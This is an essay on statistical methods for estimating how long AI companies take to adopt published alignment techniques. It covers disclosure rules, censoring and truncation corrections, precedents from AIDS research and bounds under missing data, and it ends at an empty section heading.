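California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how they apply mitigations, how they review whether those mitigations are adequate before deploying a model or using it extensively internally, and how they manage the risks of internal use. Companies also send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of these internal risks, but the summaries are confidential.

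Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their models that poses systemic risk. The report describes the safety mitigations the company has implemented and how it uses the model, including to develop other models, but the public gets at most a summary.

SB 53 allows companies to redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe, as far as it can, what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Under the EU code, a company can leave out of its public summary anything that would weaken its mitigations or reveal sensitive commercial information. A redacted passage about mitigations suggests that the company uses something it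 hasn't disclosed, but if the technique isn't named, the correct entry is still "no information".

Neither set of rules requires a company to publish a list of alignment techniques with the date it first used each one. Both focus on the most severe risks, so a method that makes a model less sycophantic may never appear in the resulting documents. The documents will still help because they give companies a regular occasion to describe their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, when most such efforts were still voluntary.

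More disclosure can look like more adoption. In the invented data, companies adopt ten techniques in each of years five to eight. Suppose they disclose half of what they adopt until a law comes into force at the start of year seven, and all of it afterwards. The record will contain five adoptions for each of years five and six and ten for each of years seven and eight, so adoption will seem to have doubled.

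The error is larger if the law also makes companies list the older techniques they still use. By the end of year six, the companies have 20 undisclosed adoptions, which all appear in year seven's documents along with that year's ten new ones. An analyst who dates each adoption by its first mention will count 30 adoptions in year seven, when only ten took place. She will also record a lag of seven years for a technique that a company adopted in year one, when the true lag was one year.

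Something like this has happened with the protection of model weights, the files needed to copy a model. Wan and colleagues cite a study of 16 companies that had promised the US government to secure theirs. By the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about how. The 2025 Index found that 8 of its 13 companies disclosed such measures, and it attributes the improvement partly to its own questions. The two groups of companies differ, but anyone who had coded silence as non-use would have recorded many security measures as new in 2025 when much of that security was probably years old.

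The analyst should note the kind of document behind each entry and whether a law required it. She can then limit comparisons between years to kinds of evidence available in all of them, such as system cards. If a document gives a date of first use, she should record it. Otherwise, she should treat the document's own date as the latest possible date of first use.

### Databases that extract techniques from documents

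Researchers can save time by using a database instead of reading every company's documents by hand. In the *LLM Safety Mechanisms Explorer* by Agafonoff, software first picks out passages that resemble the description of a technique and checks whether they support it. A Claude model then extracts the matches and verifies them against notes on each technique. The project rates a match as high-confidence if the checking software scores it above 85%.

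That percentage measures how well a passage fits the description of a technique, not the probability that a company uses the technique in a product. A paragraph about a laboratory experiment could fit extremely well. People are still labelling documents by hand to set the thresholds. Until they finish, a high percentage is a good reason to open the document but not enough to record the technique as "use documented".

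Agafonoff developed the catalogue of techniques over months of analysing what the companies report, so it can't replace a candidate list drawn up before anyone looked at outcomes. Agafonoff also merged entries that overlapped heavily, which makes companies easier to compare but means that two methods with different proposal dates may share a row.

Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for information on the six companies that submitted no report, then compared the results with their own search. For each company, the agent missed information on an average of 8 of the 100 indicators and found additional information on 13. It did best when small facts were scattered across many web pages. It did worst on how companies build their models, which usually requires reading a few long documents closely. Training methods tend to be described in such documents. The agent also returned irrelevant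 material that looked relevant, and telling the difference required an expert.

A database can report the correct number of adoptions while misidentifying some of them. In an invented example, documents establish use in 40 of 200 pairs of a technique and a company. The software finds 32 of those 40 and wrongly flags 8 other pairs. It reports the correct total of 40, but a fifth of the lags calculated from these adoptions are for pairs with no evidence of use.

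The analyst can find the 8 false matches by opening all 40 documents. The 8 missed adoptions are harder to find because they are among the 160 pairs that the software passed over. If she reads the documents for a random 40 of those pairs, she should expect to find about 2 missed adoptions, which suggests about 8 in all. She could easily find none or four in a sample that small, so she should report the estimate as rough. The check also can't find adoptions that the company never wrote down.

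## Correcting for unfinished lags and for techniques never adopted

An analyst may have found and dated every adoption so far, but companies will adopt some of the remaining techniques after she closes her data and will never adopt others. Statistical methods can allow for this, but her choice of method depends on how she selected the techniques. A list of all candidate techniques needs a method for right censoring, while a list of only adopted techniques needs a correction for right truncation. In *A framework for leveraging machine learning tools to estimate personalized survival curves*, Wolock, Gilbert and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in medicine between studies that follow people forward and those, such as autopsy studies, that can include only people who have already died.

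The full list is a much better starting point because only it can show how often companies adopt anything. Neither method can find adoptions that companies have hidden.

### Following all 160 techniques

The standard method for censored data is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It gives S(t), the share of candidates still unadopted t years after their proposal. *Estimand-based Inference in Presence of Long-Term Survivors* (2024) writes it as a product with one factor for each age at which an event occurs:

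S(t) = product of (1 − d/y) over all such ages up to t

Here d is the number of techniques that companies adopt at a given age, and y is the number that were still unadopted and under observation just before that age. The invented data set has only two such ages.

| Invented data: age | Unadopted and still followed (y) | Adopted at this age (d) | Fraction left | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 160 | 40 | 120/160 | 0.75 |
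| 5 years | 60 | 20 | 40/60 | 0.75 × 40/60 = 0.5 |

After the first year, 120 techniques remain. Of these, 60 date from years five to eight, and their follow-up ends before they are five years old. The analyst drops each one from the count on the day its follow-up ends, without treating it as a failure. By then it has already helped her establish that companies adopt a quarter of all techniques within a year.

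The curve ends at 0.5, so the estimated eventual adoption share π is 0.5, which is the true value. Only 37.5% of techniques had been adopted by the closing day. A planner can also read from the curve that a technique has a 25% chance of being adopted within one year and a 50% chance within five.

The analyst could have reached the same π by using only the 80 techniques from years one to four, of which companies adopted 40. That would have discarded half her evidence about the first year. With real lags, which are scattered over many ages, she would lose more evidence. Including the younger techniques requires her to assume that companies will adopt them as often between their first and fifth years as they did the older ones.

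A list compiled after its proposals were published needs an adjustment for late entry. Learning from human feedback was already 35 months old when Hubinger's survey of eleven proposals appeared in May 2020. An analyst who starts from that survey should count the technique among those still awaiting adoption only at ages above 35 months. Otherwise she includes nearly three years of waiting for techniques that were still prominent in 2020, but none for those that no longer were. Keiding and Gill, in *Random truncation models and Markov processes*, note that Kaplan and Meier's original paper already dealt with late entry, although many later authors overlooked this.

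### Working backwards from 60 successes

An analyst who has only the 60 successes starts with the longest lag, five years. Only techniques with at least five years of follow-up could have shown this lag, and the 40 successes from years one to four had that much. Of these 40, 20 took five years. Half of all lags are therefore five years and the other half must be one year, so the mean is 3 years. This matches the true mean, while the uncorrected average is 2.33 years.

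When there are more than two possible lags, an analyst repeats the same calculation for each lag j. As Seaman and colleagues explain, she takes the techniques with at least j years of follow-up and divides the number of lags equal to j by the number of lags of j or less. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the share of lags shorter than j among those no longer than j, and multiplying these shares together gives the whole distribution. This is the Kaplan–Meier method with time reversed. The astronomer Lynden-Bell published it in 1971 for a sample of quasars.

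The 20 fast adoptions from years five to eight do not affect the result, so the false speedup they create in the raw data disappears.

Ignoring truncation can cause very large errors. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* simulated reactions that occur at a constant rate. When only a quarter of all lags were short enough to fit into the longest follow-up, the uncorrected estimate of the rate was about 11 times too high. Increasing the sample from 100 cases to 500 barely changed this. The corrected estimate was 5% to 14% too high with 500 cases but 46% to 60% too high with 100. In some of the smaller samples, the software found no solution.

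The corrected curve is easy to misread because it always reaches 100% by the longest lag the data could contain. According to the documentation for flexsurv's *survrtrunc*, a software function that does this calculation, the function does not estimate the untruncated curve. A chart of the successes in the invented example would show every adoption complete within five years. A reader could wrongly conclude that companies adopt every technique within five years, when they never adopt half of them.

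### The correction applied to six real adoptions

For the six publicly known adoptions, with December 2026 as the closing date, the same steps give a corrected share of one half for lags of 55 months. That is the longest lag, and it belongs to learning from human feedback. Only that technique and the filtering of training data have been public long enough to show such a lag, and one of the two did.

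The next-longest lag is filtering's 35 months. Among techniques with lags no longer than that, only filtering and Constitutional AI have at least 35 months of follow-up, and again one of the two took that long. So another quarter of the distribution goes to 35 months, and the last quarter goes to the four shortest lags (3, 3, −3 and −16 months), which average −3.25. The corrected mean is 0.5 × 55 + 0.25 × 35 − 0.25 × 3.25, or about 35 months, compared with a plain average of 12.8 for the six lags. The median rises from 3 months to somewhere between 35 and 55.

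These figures are too unreliable for planning, because one technique out of two determines half the distribution. Seaman and colleagues advise shortening the window when few records have the longest follow-up. Limiting the analysis to lags of up to 48 months excludes learning from human feedback. Filtering then gets half of the distribution and the four shortest lags share the other half, so the mean falls to 0.5 × 35 − 0.5 × 3.25, or about 16 months. The correction also assumes that techniques from 2017 and 2024 have the same underlying lags, although OpenAI had no suitable product for most of the earlier period. Still, the exercise gives good reason to distrust the uncorrected median of 3 months.

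### Why π cancels

No amount of work on the successes will produce an estimate of π. To see why, let g(t) be the fraction of eventual adoptions that have a lag of exactly t. (If lags can take any value, g is the density of G.) Consider a technique with follow-up time c. The probability that companies adopt it with lag t is π · g(t). The probability that it gets into a file of successes at all is π · G(c), since companies have to adopt it eventually and do so within c. For a technique that is in the file, the probability of a lag of t is therefore

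(π · g(t)) / (π · G(c)) = g(t) / G(c)

If researchers in the invented world had proposed 1,000 techniques a year instead of 20, and companies had adopted the same ten from each year, π would be 1% instead of 50%, but the file of 60 successes would be identical.

On a full list, π does not cancel. An adopted technique contributes a factor of π · g(t) to the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole data set for given values of the unknowns. An unadopted technique contributes 1 − π · G(c), the probability that it is still unadopted after c years. In the next table, p is the fraction of eventual adoptions that take one year.

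| Invented data | Techniques | Contribution of each, full list | Contribution of each, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adoptions, years 1–4 | 20 | π · p | p |
| Slow adoptions, years 1–4 | 20 | π · (1 − p) | 1 − p |
| Fast adoptions, years 5–8 | 20 | π · p | p / p = 1 |
| Unadopted, years 1–4 | 40 | 1 − π | No row |
| Unadopted, years 5–8 | 60 | 1 − π · p | No row |

Multiplying the contributions for all 160 techniques gives a likelihood that is highest when π and p are both 0.5, which agrees with the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The successes alone also give an estimate of 0.5 for p, but they can't be used to estimate π because their column does not contain it. Recent fast adoptions have an entry of 1 in that column because any success from those years must be fast, whatever p is, so they provide no information about speed.

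Medical statisticians call the full-list version a mixture cure model. Its notation varies between sources and is worth checking before borrowing software or formulas. For example, *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* uses π for the cured share, which corresponds to the share of techniques that companies never adopt.

### The precedent of AIDS

Researchers faced the same problem in the 1980s when they tried to find out how long HIV infection takes to develop into AIDS. Nobody knew when most patients had been infected, except for those infected by a blood transfusion, whose transfusion dates were on record. The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) collected these transfusion cases, but its data included only people who had already developed AIDS.

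Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric analysis of truncated survival-data, with application to AIDS*, addressed the problem that nobody knew how many people transfusions had infected. They reversed time to make the data manageable and estimated only what they called the "identifiable aspects" of the delay. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1989), in *Inference Based on Retrospective Ascertainment*, showed that the total number of infections and the percentiles of the delay, such as its median, could not be estimated from the data without further assumptions.

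The short observation period made matters worse. The documentation for coxrt, a software package for right-truncated data, uses a subset of the CDC cases in which infection occurred from January 1983 onwards and observation ended in June 1986, so the longest delay it could contain was 3.5 years. In *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion*, Medley, Anderson and Cox (1987) estimated a mean incubation period of 8.23 years for people infected between the ages of 5 and 59, and 1.97 years for younger children. Earlier analyses had produced means of 4.5 and 15 years.

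Such wide disagreement was possible because researchers had to assume the shape of the part of the distribution they could not see. Roberts and Dangerfield (1991), in *System dynamics and statistics*, fitted four shapes to 2,093 American transfusion cases.

| Assumed shape | Mean delay | Share of infected people who ever develop AIDS | Infected transfusions up to March 1985 | Misfit (lower is better) |
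|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 8.9 years | 72% | 2,016 | 3,315 |
| Erlang type 2 | 19.8 years | 99% | 3,506 | 3,334 |
| Erlang type 3 | 10.9 years | 96% | 1,890 | 3,436 |
| Normal | 14.3 years | 100% | 8,715 | 4,250 |

The two best fits are less than 1% apart, but one mean is more than twice the other. Roberts and Dangerfield explain that many infections with long delays would produce the same early cases as few infections with short delays. They could partly check the results against other facts. For instance, the Erlang type 3 curve implies fewer infected transfusions than the 1,986 that had already led to reported cases. An analyst of alignment techniques who fits a smooth curve to a few successes will face the same trade-off between the number of proposals and the length of the lag.

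Better data on when people were infected improved estimates of the AIDS incubation period more than fitting a better curve did. Lui, Darrow and Rutherford (1988), in *A model-based estimate of the mean incubation period for AIDS*, used a cohort of 84 gay and bisexual men whose year of infection they could determine. *Incubation period of AIDS in San Francisco* (1989) combined diagnosis dates with what researchers knew about when infections had occurred in the city's gay community. It estimated a median of 9.8 years, with less uncertainty than previous estimates.

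After decades of follow-up, researchers could observe the end of most delays between HIV infection and AIDS. In *Twenty-seven year surveillance of blood transfusion recipients infected with HIV-1*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2018) observed 212 people in Hebei province, China, who had received no antiviral treatment before they fell ill. By the end of 2010, 191 had developed AIDS, after an average of 115 months (9.6 years). This group may still over-represent people who fell ill, because hospitals found many of the province's transfusion cases through diagnostic tests.

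The San Francisco approach suggests that an analyst with a list of successful alignment techniques can estimate π without following every failure, as long as she knows how many techniques researchers proposed each year. In the invented data, the 80 proposals from years one to four have had time for all their eventual adoptions. According to the truncation correction, the 80 from years five to eight have had time for half of theirs. Together they are equivalent to 80 + 40 = 120 proposals with full follow-up, and 60 successes out of 120 gives an estimated π of 0.5. The count of proposals has to use the same definition of a technique as the list of successes, because a broader definition that doubled the count would halve the estimate.

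The AIDS researchers also wanted to compare groups of patients, which truncation makes harder. The coxrt documentation uses simulated data to show that two groups with quite different delays can look almost identical when follow-up is short, because only the quickest members of the slower group have entered the data. If a few adopted techniques from universities turned out to have lags as short as those of the companies' own methods, truncation could be the reason. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991), in *Regression models for right truncated data with applications to AIDS incubation times*, developed regression methods that allow for truncation in such comparisons, but an analyst would need far more than six adoptions to use them.

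### "Never" and "not yet"

A Kaplan–Meier curve can stop falling even though companies will later adopt some of the remaining techniques. In the invented data, the curve is flat from one year to five, drops at five, and is flat again until eight. If data collection had stopped at the end of year four, the full list would have contained 80 techniques, with 20 adoptions at one year and none after that. The curve would have levelled off at 0.75, and the analyst would have concluded that π was 25%, half its true value.

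*Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* explains that the level of the plateau estimates the cured share only if follow-up is long enough that the curve would stay flat afterwards. The longest follow-up has to be at least as long as the longest possible lag, which the analyst doesn't know and wouldn't learn from a shorter study.

Statistical tests can help assess whether follow-up is sufficient. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) proposes fitting a mixture cure model and comparing its estimate of the cured share with the last value of the Kaplan–Meier curve. If the curve is still well above the estimate, it probably has further to fall. The test depends on the fitted model being right. If the invented data were closed at year four, a model with a single peak at one year would fit perfectly and put the cured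 share at 0.75, exactly where the curve ends, so the test would not detect a problem. Seaman and colleagues warn of the same danger with COVID-19 deaths, since some patients might survive on ventilators for much longer than the rest.

The data are also thinnest at the end of the curve. *No cure for cure models* calls inferring behaviour at infinity from this part of the curve "wishful thinking". In the full invented data, the analyst is still watching 30 unadopted techniques at an age of six years, 20 at seven and 10 at eight. If companies adopted 2% of such old techniques each year, there would still be about a 30% chance of seeing no adoption at any of those three ages. Over twenty years, that rate would lead to the adoption of a third of the remaining techniques, raising the adopted share from 50% to 67%.

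Cancer researchers can judge a plateau partly by experience. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* reports that relapses after a certain kind of melanoma treatment level off after about five years, based on a research group's earlier trials. Alignment researchers have no earlier generation of techniques to learn from, so it is safer to report the share adopted within the longest well-observed period than to treat the end of the curve as π.

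A planner with a deadline two years away can read F(2) directly from the Kaplan–Meier curve. She doesn't need π, because it makes no difference to her whether companies will adopt the remaining techniques in ten years or never. The distinction matters more to a funder who wants to know what share of research is eventually used.

### Superseded techniques

Sometimes a better method replaces a technique before any company has used it. Kaplan–Meier assumes that techniques the analyst stops following have the same prospects of adoption as those she still follows. A superseded technique has much worse prospects, so it would be a mistake to stop following it on the day it is replaced, as she does with the others when her data close. Medical statisticians call this kind of event a competing risk: a patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer have a relapse of cancer.

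Suppose that in the invented data, five of the ten never-adopted techniques from each year become obsolete two years after they are proposed. If the analyst drops them at that point, she is following only 40 techniques at age five instead of 60. Companies adopt 20 of the 40, so S(5) is 0.75 × 20/40, or 0.375, and the estimated π rises to 62.5%, although the true share is still 50%.

The remedy is to keep superseded techniques on the list as unadopted until the data cutoff. The analyst will then also notice if a company revives one. She can record when each technique became obsolete in a separate column, which would help her distinguish methods that lost to a rival from methods that nobody wanted.

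An estimate of π made in this way depends on how quickly new methods replace old ones. If AI systems begin to produce improved versions of techniques every month, most techniques could be obsolete before a company has time to adopt them. The eventual adoption share, π, would then fall even if companies were as interested in alignment research as before.

### When lags change over the years

Both methods assume that a technique's lag does not depend on the year it was proposed. The equivalent assumption may have failed in AIDS research. *Transfusion-associated AIDS cases in Europe* (1991) reports estimates of 6.5 to 11 years for the median delay from infection to AIDS in adults, depending on the assumed shape of the distribution and on whether the analysis stopped with diagnoses from 1987 or 1988. The study suggests that the closing year may have affected the estimates because more infected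 people were being treated before they developed AIDS, which lengthened the delay.

For alignment, a speedup is more likely. Suppose that from year five of the invented history onwards, companies adopt ten of each year's proposed techniques after one year and none after five years. The true mean lag falls from 3 years to 1, while π stays at 0.5. The truncation correction still gives a mean of 3 years, because it estimates the split between fast and slow adoptions entirely from years one to four. The analyst would see twice as many fast adoptions among recent techniques as before, but would see the same increase if the number of proposals had doubled instead.

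With the full list she can detect the change. Companies adopted 25% of the techniques from years one to four within a year, and 50% of those from years five to eight. She has to calculate these figures separately because a single Kaplan–Meier curve for all 160 techniques would combine the recent techniques' faster first-year adoptions with the older techniques' fifth-year adoptions. That curve ends at 100/160 × 40/60, or 0.42, so it puts π at 58%, although the true share was 50% throughout.

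Statisticians can also test whether lags in truncated data are related to the starting date. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* reanalysed 295 of the CDC transfusion cases and found no strong evidence of such a relation. But such a test can compare two cases only if each was followed long enough for a lag as long as the other's to be observed. It would find no relation in the sped-up version of the invented data, because no technique from years five to eight could have shown a five-year lag. For the same reason, finding no relation in a short list of alignment successes would mean very little.

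### Growth in the number of proposals

One way to estimate the lag is to take the alignment techniques that companies adopted in the past year and trace each one back to its original paper. This avoids truncation, because every adoption in the sample is complete and the papers can be any age. However, the result depends on how fast the field is growing.

Suppose that proposals in the invented world double every year and have done so for a long time, while companies still adopt a quarter of them after one year and a quarter after five. The slow adoptions in any given year come from a cohort proposed four years before the cohort that supplies the fast ones, and therefore only one sixteenth as large. For every slow adoption there are 16 fast ones. In general, doubling gives a lag of t years a weight of 2^(−t), so the average lag is

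(1 × 1/2 + 5 × 1/32) / (1/2 + 1/32) = 21/17

or about 1.2 years. The true mean is still 3. Waiting for more data would not help, because the same thing happens every year for as long as the growth continues. If proposals halved every year instead, the slow adoptions would dominate, and the average would be almost 4.8 years.

Doubling is not an extreme assumption, since Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers at major conferences slightly more than doubled each year, on average, between 2020 and 2025. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by only about 20% a year, which would give an average lag of 2.3 years in the invented example. The bias depends, however, on growth in the number of proposals that companies will eventually adopt. If companies adopt the same number from each year's papers, however many there are, growth in papers lowers π but does not bias the average lag.

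An analyst who knows the growth rate can undo the weighting by multiplying each lag's frequency by 2^t. In the example, 16 fast adoptions become 32 and the single slow one also becomes 32, so the mean is 3 years again. The correction is very sensitive to the growth rate. Seaman and colleagues studied 304 people who had died with COVID-19 in Britain by early April 2020, an average of 7.1 days after their first symptoms. One of their models gave a corrected mean of 19 days when they estimated from the data that the epidemic doubled roughly every 6.3 days, but 36 days when they assumed a doubling time of about 5 days from an earlier study.

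It is usually better to group techniques by when researchers proposed them, as Charniga and colleagues recommend for diseases. Growth in the number of proposals then does not bias the truncation correction. If proposals double every year, each of the hypothetical cohorts from years one to four still contains as many slow adoptions as fast ones, and the corrected mean is still 3 years.

Researchers have disagreed about whether to correct for growth as well as truncation. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, complained that none of the published estimates they collected accounted for both truncation and exponential growth, and produced their own that did. Charniga and colleagues later advised against methods that adjust for both at once, because these correct for the missing long delays twice and so overestimate the mean. This advice seems right for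 an analyst who groups techniques by proposal date. But even their preferred method estimated the mean poorly in simulated epidemics with very rapid growth and long delays, and alignment research may well have both.

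## Testing how far the estimate could be wrong and reporting it

Corrections for censoring and truncation can't repair bad data. A Kaplan–Meier curve counts every technique without a known adoption as unadopted, and it covers only the techniques on the analyst's list. She can rarely confirm that companies disclosed every adoption or that her list is complete, but she can calculate how much her estimate would change if some adoptions or techniques were missing.

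Epidemiologists call this quantitative bias analysis. They recalculate a result under different assumptions about errors that the data can't reveal. Morris and colleagues describe an example from a study of British research on heart disease. With an estimated lag of 17 years between research and benefit, the health gains gave a return of 9% a year. Assuming a lag of 10 years raised the return to 13%, and assuming 25 years lowered it to 6%.

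### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below uses the same invented history, in which the true mean lag is three years and companies adopt half of all techniques within five years.

| Invented data: what goes wrong | Average lag of known successes | Average after truncation correction | Estimated adoption within 1 year | Estimated adoption within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.33 years | 3 years | 25% | 50% |
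| Companies hide a quarter of adoptions, fast and slow alike | 2.33 years | 3 years | 19% | 37.5% |
| Companies disclose all fast adoptions but only half the slow ones | 1.8 years | 2.33 years | 25% | 37.5% |
| Half the never-adopted techniques are missing from the list | 2.33 years | 3 years | 33% | 67% |
| Companies hide a quarter of adoptions, and half the never-adopted techniques are missing | 2.33 years | 3 years | 25% | 50% |

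If companies hide a quarter of their adoptions regardless of speed, the analyst knows of 30 fast and 15 slow adoptions, and their average lag doesn't change. The hidden adoptions stay on her list as apparent failures. She sees companies adopt 30 of 160 techniques after one year, and 15 of the 65 that still seem unadopted at five years. The estimated share still unadopted after five years is 130/160 × 50/65, or 62.5%, so her estimate of adoption within five years falls from 50% to 37.5%.

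Secrecy about slow adoptions distorts the lag as well. If companies disclose only half of them, the truncation correction raises the average from 1.8 years to 2.33, still well short of 3, because the file for years one to four now contains 20 fast adoptions and only 10 slow ones. (The corrected figure matches the uncorrected average in the first row only by coincidence.)

An incomplete list has the opposite effect on the adoption share. If half the never-adopted techniques are missing, the list shrinks from 160 entries to 120, and estimated adoption within five years rises to 67%. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (Schimmack, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to scientific papers. If 50 of 100 studies find a statistically significant effect and half of the other 50 go unpublished, two-thirds of the published studies will report one.

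### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

In the last row of the table, two errors cancel exactly. The analyst's list is three-quarters as long as in the first row, but its proportions are the same, so she could not detect either error from her data.

She could then make her estimate worse by correcting only one error. Allowing only for hidden adoptions would raise it from 50% to 67%, and allowing only for the missing failures would lower it to 33%. Allowing for both gives the correct figure, 50%.

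In *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026) compared correcting one kind of bias at a time with correcting all of them together, using 1,000 simulated data sets modelled on a study of breastfeeding and childhood asthma. Correcting one at a time left the estimated effect wrong by about half its true size or more, while correcting all of them together left an error of about 5%. In the real asthma study, the choice of approach made little difference.

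Errors can also add up. Suppose the list contains every never-adopted technique twice, under different names, and companies hide a quarter of adoptions. The duplicates alone would lower estimated five-year adoption to 33%, and the secrecy alone to 37.5%. Together they would lower it to 25%.

An analyst needs evidence from outside her data to estimate the size of each error. She might estimate the gaps in her list from its overlap with a second one, and ask former employees what share of adoptions companies disclose. If she finds no such evidence, she can still calculate how large an error would change a decision. Suppose a planner will go ahead with a project only if at least half of all techniques reach a product within five years, and the estimate is 37.5%. If companies hide a quarter of their adoptions, the true share is 50%. It's quite plausible that they hide that many, so the planner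 shouldn't cancel the project because of this estimate alone.

### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who doesn't know whether companies adopted some of the techniques can also calculate the adopted share twice, first assuming they adopted none of those techniques and then assuming they adopted all of them. That way, she doesn't have to guess which ones they adopted.

In the invented data, the 80 techniques from years one to four all have at least five years of follow-up. Suppose documents show that companies adopted 30 of them within five years and did not adopt another 20, while the outcome of the remaining 30 is unknown. With n techniques, a known adoptions and u unknown outcomes, the range is

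a/n ≤ F(5) ≤ (a + u)/n

or 30/80 to 60/80. Companies adopted between 37.5% and 75% of the techniques within five years.

Manski (2026) shows in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the width of such a range always equals the share of outcomes that are missing, here 30/80. Collecting more data of the same kind won't narrow it. With 800 techniques and 300 unknown outcomes, the range would still be 37.5% to 75%. To narrow it, the analyst would need to find out what happened to some of the 300.

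Researchers usually get a single number by assuming that the unknown cases resemble the known ones. Companies adopted 30 of the 50 techniques with known outcomes, so this assumption gives 60%. Manski thinks the assumption is rarely credible when researchers only observe what happens. It is wrong in the invented world, where companies adopted only 10 of the 30 techniques with unknown outcomes, which makes the true share 40 of 80, or 50%.

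A weaker assumption can still narrow the range. Since companies seldom mention what they rejected, it is reasonable to assume that adoption is no more common among the unknown techniques than among the known ones. This lowers the upper limit from 75% to 60%. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable. An analyst should therefore report the widest range first and then show how much each assumption narrows it.

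She can narrow the range in a different way if companies were more open about some techniques than others. Suppose that the 80 techniques split like this:

| Invented data: year of proposal | Adopted within 5 years | Not adopted | Unknown | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–2 | 18 | 14 | 8 | 45% to 65% |
| Years 3–4 | 12 | 6 | 22 | 30% to 85% |

If companies were equally willing to adopt techniques from both periods, the true share must lie in both ranges, so it is between 45% and 65%. If the ranges hadn't overlapped, she would have known the assumption was false.

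For real alignment techniques, the range is much wider. Hubinger's eleven proposals are made up of ten parts. Public documents show that companies have used one of them, and for the other nine, either nobody has searched for evidence of use or the evidence is unclear. The share that companies have used so far is therefore between 10% and 100%.

Critics may find such a range too wide to be useful. In 1954 the statistician William Cochran and two colleagues suggested that survey researchers calculate the largest error that missing answers could cause, but in 1977 Cochran played the idea down because the resulting values were too large. Manski defends a wide range as an accurate account of what the data can establish, and he calls the alternative "incredible certitude". *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification (2020)* likewise treats knowledge of a quantity as a matter of degree, so researchers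 can learn something about a quantity without establishing its exact value.

Manski has the better argument, partly because a range can be enough to make a decision. If the chance of adoption is between 37.5% and 75%, a planner who needs only a one-in-three chance can go ahead, and one who needs 80% should look for another plan. A planner whose threshold lies inside the range can choose the option that limits how much she could lose by being wrong, a rule called minimax regret. Suppose a project is worth 1 if a company adopts the technique within five years and 0 otherwise, and her alternative is worth 0.5 for certain. Compared with the better choice, she loses at most 0.125 on average by picking the project (if the true chance is 37.5%) and at most 0.25 by picking the alternative (if it is 75%), so the rule favours the project.

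### Sixteen techniques instead of 160

Apart from missing information, a small number of cases makes the estimate uncertain, because a few chance events could have changed it considerably. This matters to a planner even if her list of past techniques is complete, since she wants to know how the next one is likely to fare.

Suppose the invented data contained a tenth as many techniques in every category: 16 proposals, with 4 known adoptions after one year and 2 after five. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of adoption within five years would still be 50%. Roskes (2025), in *KoMbine*, gives the standard formula for an approximate 95% interval around the share left unadopted, which is due to Greenwood:

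S(t) ± 1.96 × S(t) × √(sum of d/(y(y − d)))

The counts d and y are the same as in the Kaplan–Meier formula. Here the sum is 4/(16 × 12) + 2/(6 × 4), or 0.104, and the interval is 0.5 ± 0.32, so the share of techniques adopted within five years could be from about 18% to 82%. With all 160 techniques, the interval would be 40% to 60%.

Four-fifths of the sum comes from its second term, which depends on the six techniques still under observation at age five, so doubling the number of recent proposals would narrow the interval only to 19–81%. Finding more old techniques would do more to improve the five-year estimate.

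The wide interval is probably still too narrow. Fay, Mateja and Grieco (2026), in *Comparing Two Survival Functions at a Fixed Timepoint*, note that Greenwood's formula tends to underestimate the uncertainty, especially in small samples. The formula also ignores techniques that drop out of observation between adoptions. In the full invented data, the number of unadopted techniques under observation falls from 30 at age six to 10 at age eight, but the interval stays the same width. Roskes gives a second version of the formula, on a logarithmic scale, that produces an interval of 24% to 82% for the 16 techniques. The lower limit therefore depends noticeably on which approximation the analyst picks.

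The standard formula fails when every outcome is the same, because it gives an interval of zero width. Fay and colleagues describe an experiment in which all 20 catfish given one vaccine survived a parasite and all 20 unvaccinated fish died. The usual method put the difference in survival at 100 percentage points with no uncertainty. Similarly, if companies had adopted none of an analyst's ten alignment techniques, the formula would give an interval of 0% to 0%, while an exact calculation gives 0% to 31%. Fay and colleagues recommend the beta product confidence procedure, which agrees with the exact calculation when every technique has full follow-up and also works when some don't.

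All these intervals assume that adoptions are independent. If one company redesigns its training and adopts three new methods at once, those adoptions provide less information than three separate decisions would. This is a concern here because OpenAI accounts for five of the six publicly known adoptions.

When a sample is small and some outcomes are unknown, the data can leave the adoption rate very uncertain. Among eight techniques with three known adoptions, two known failures and three unknowns, the rate could be anywhere from 37.5%, if all the unknowns failed, to 75%, if all were adopted. Allowing for chance at both ends widens the range to roughly 9% to 97%.

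### The objection that there are too few adoptions

Six adoptions may be too few to justify these methods. The corrected mean for the real list was 35 months with one choice of window and 16 with another, and a decimal point or a smooth curve would make these figures look more reliable than they are. Fitting several distributions or comparing universities with companies would be a waste of time with so little data.

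But the objection doesn't justify going back to the simple average, which relies on the same six successes and also assumes that no slow adoptions are missing. A small sample makes that bias harder to detect without reducing it. In Schimmack's simulations, tests for publication bias often missed it even with 1,000 studies, when the studies' true effects varied and the data didn't fit the test's assumptions. Finding no signs of selection in a list of six techniques is therefore almost no evidence that selection is absent. Schimmack recommends estimating how much bias the data still allow instead of asking whether a test finds any.

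The number of adoptions is also a poor measure of how much evidence there is. Suppose an analyst establishes that companies adopted none of 30 techniques within five years. An exact 95% interval for the share adopted in that time runs from 0% to only 12%, which is much more useful to a planner than six adoption lags without a list of failures. When there are few adoptions, it is sensible to do simple calculations, report the counts and put the remaining effort into finding out what happened to old proposals.

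### When a list of successes is enough

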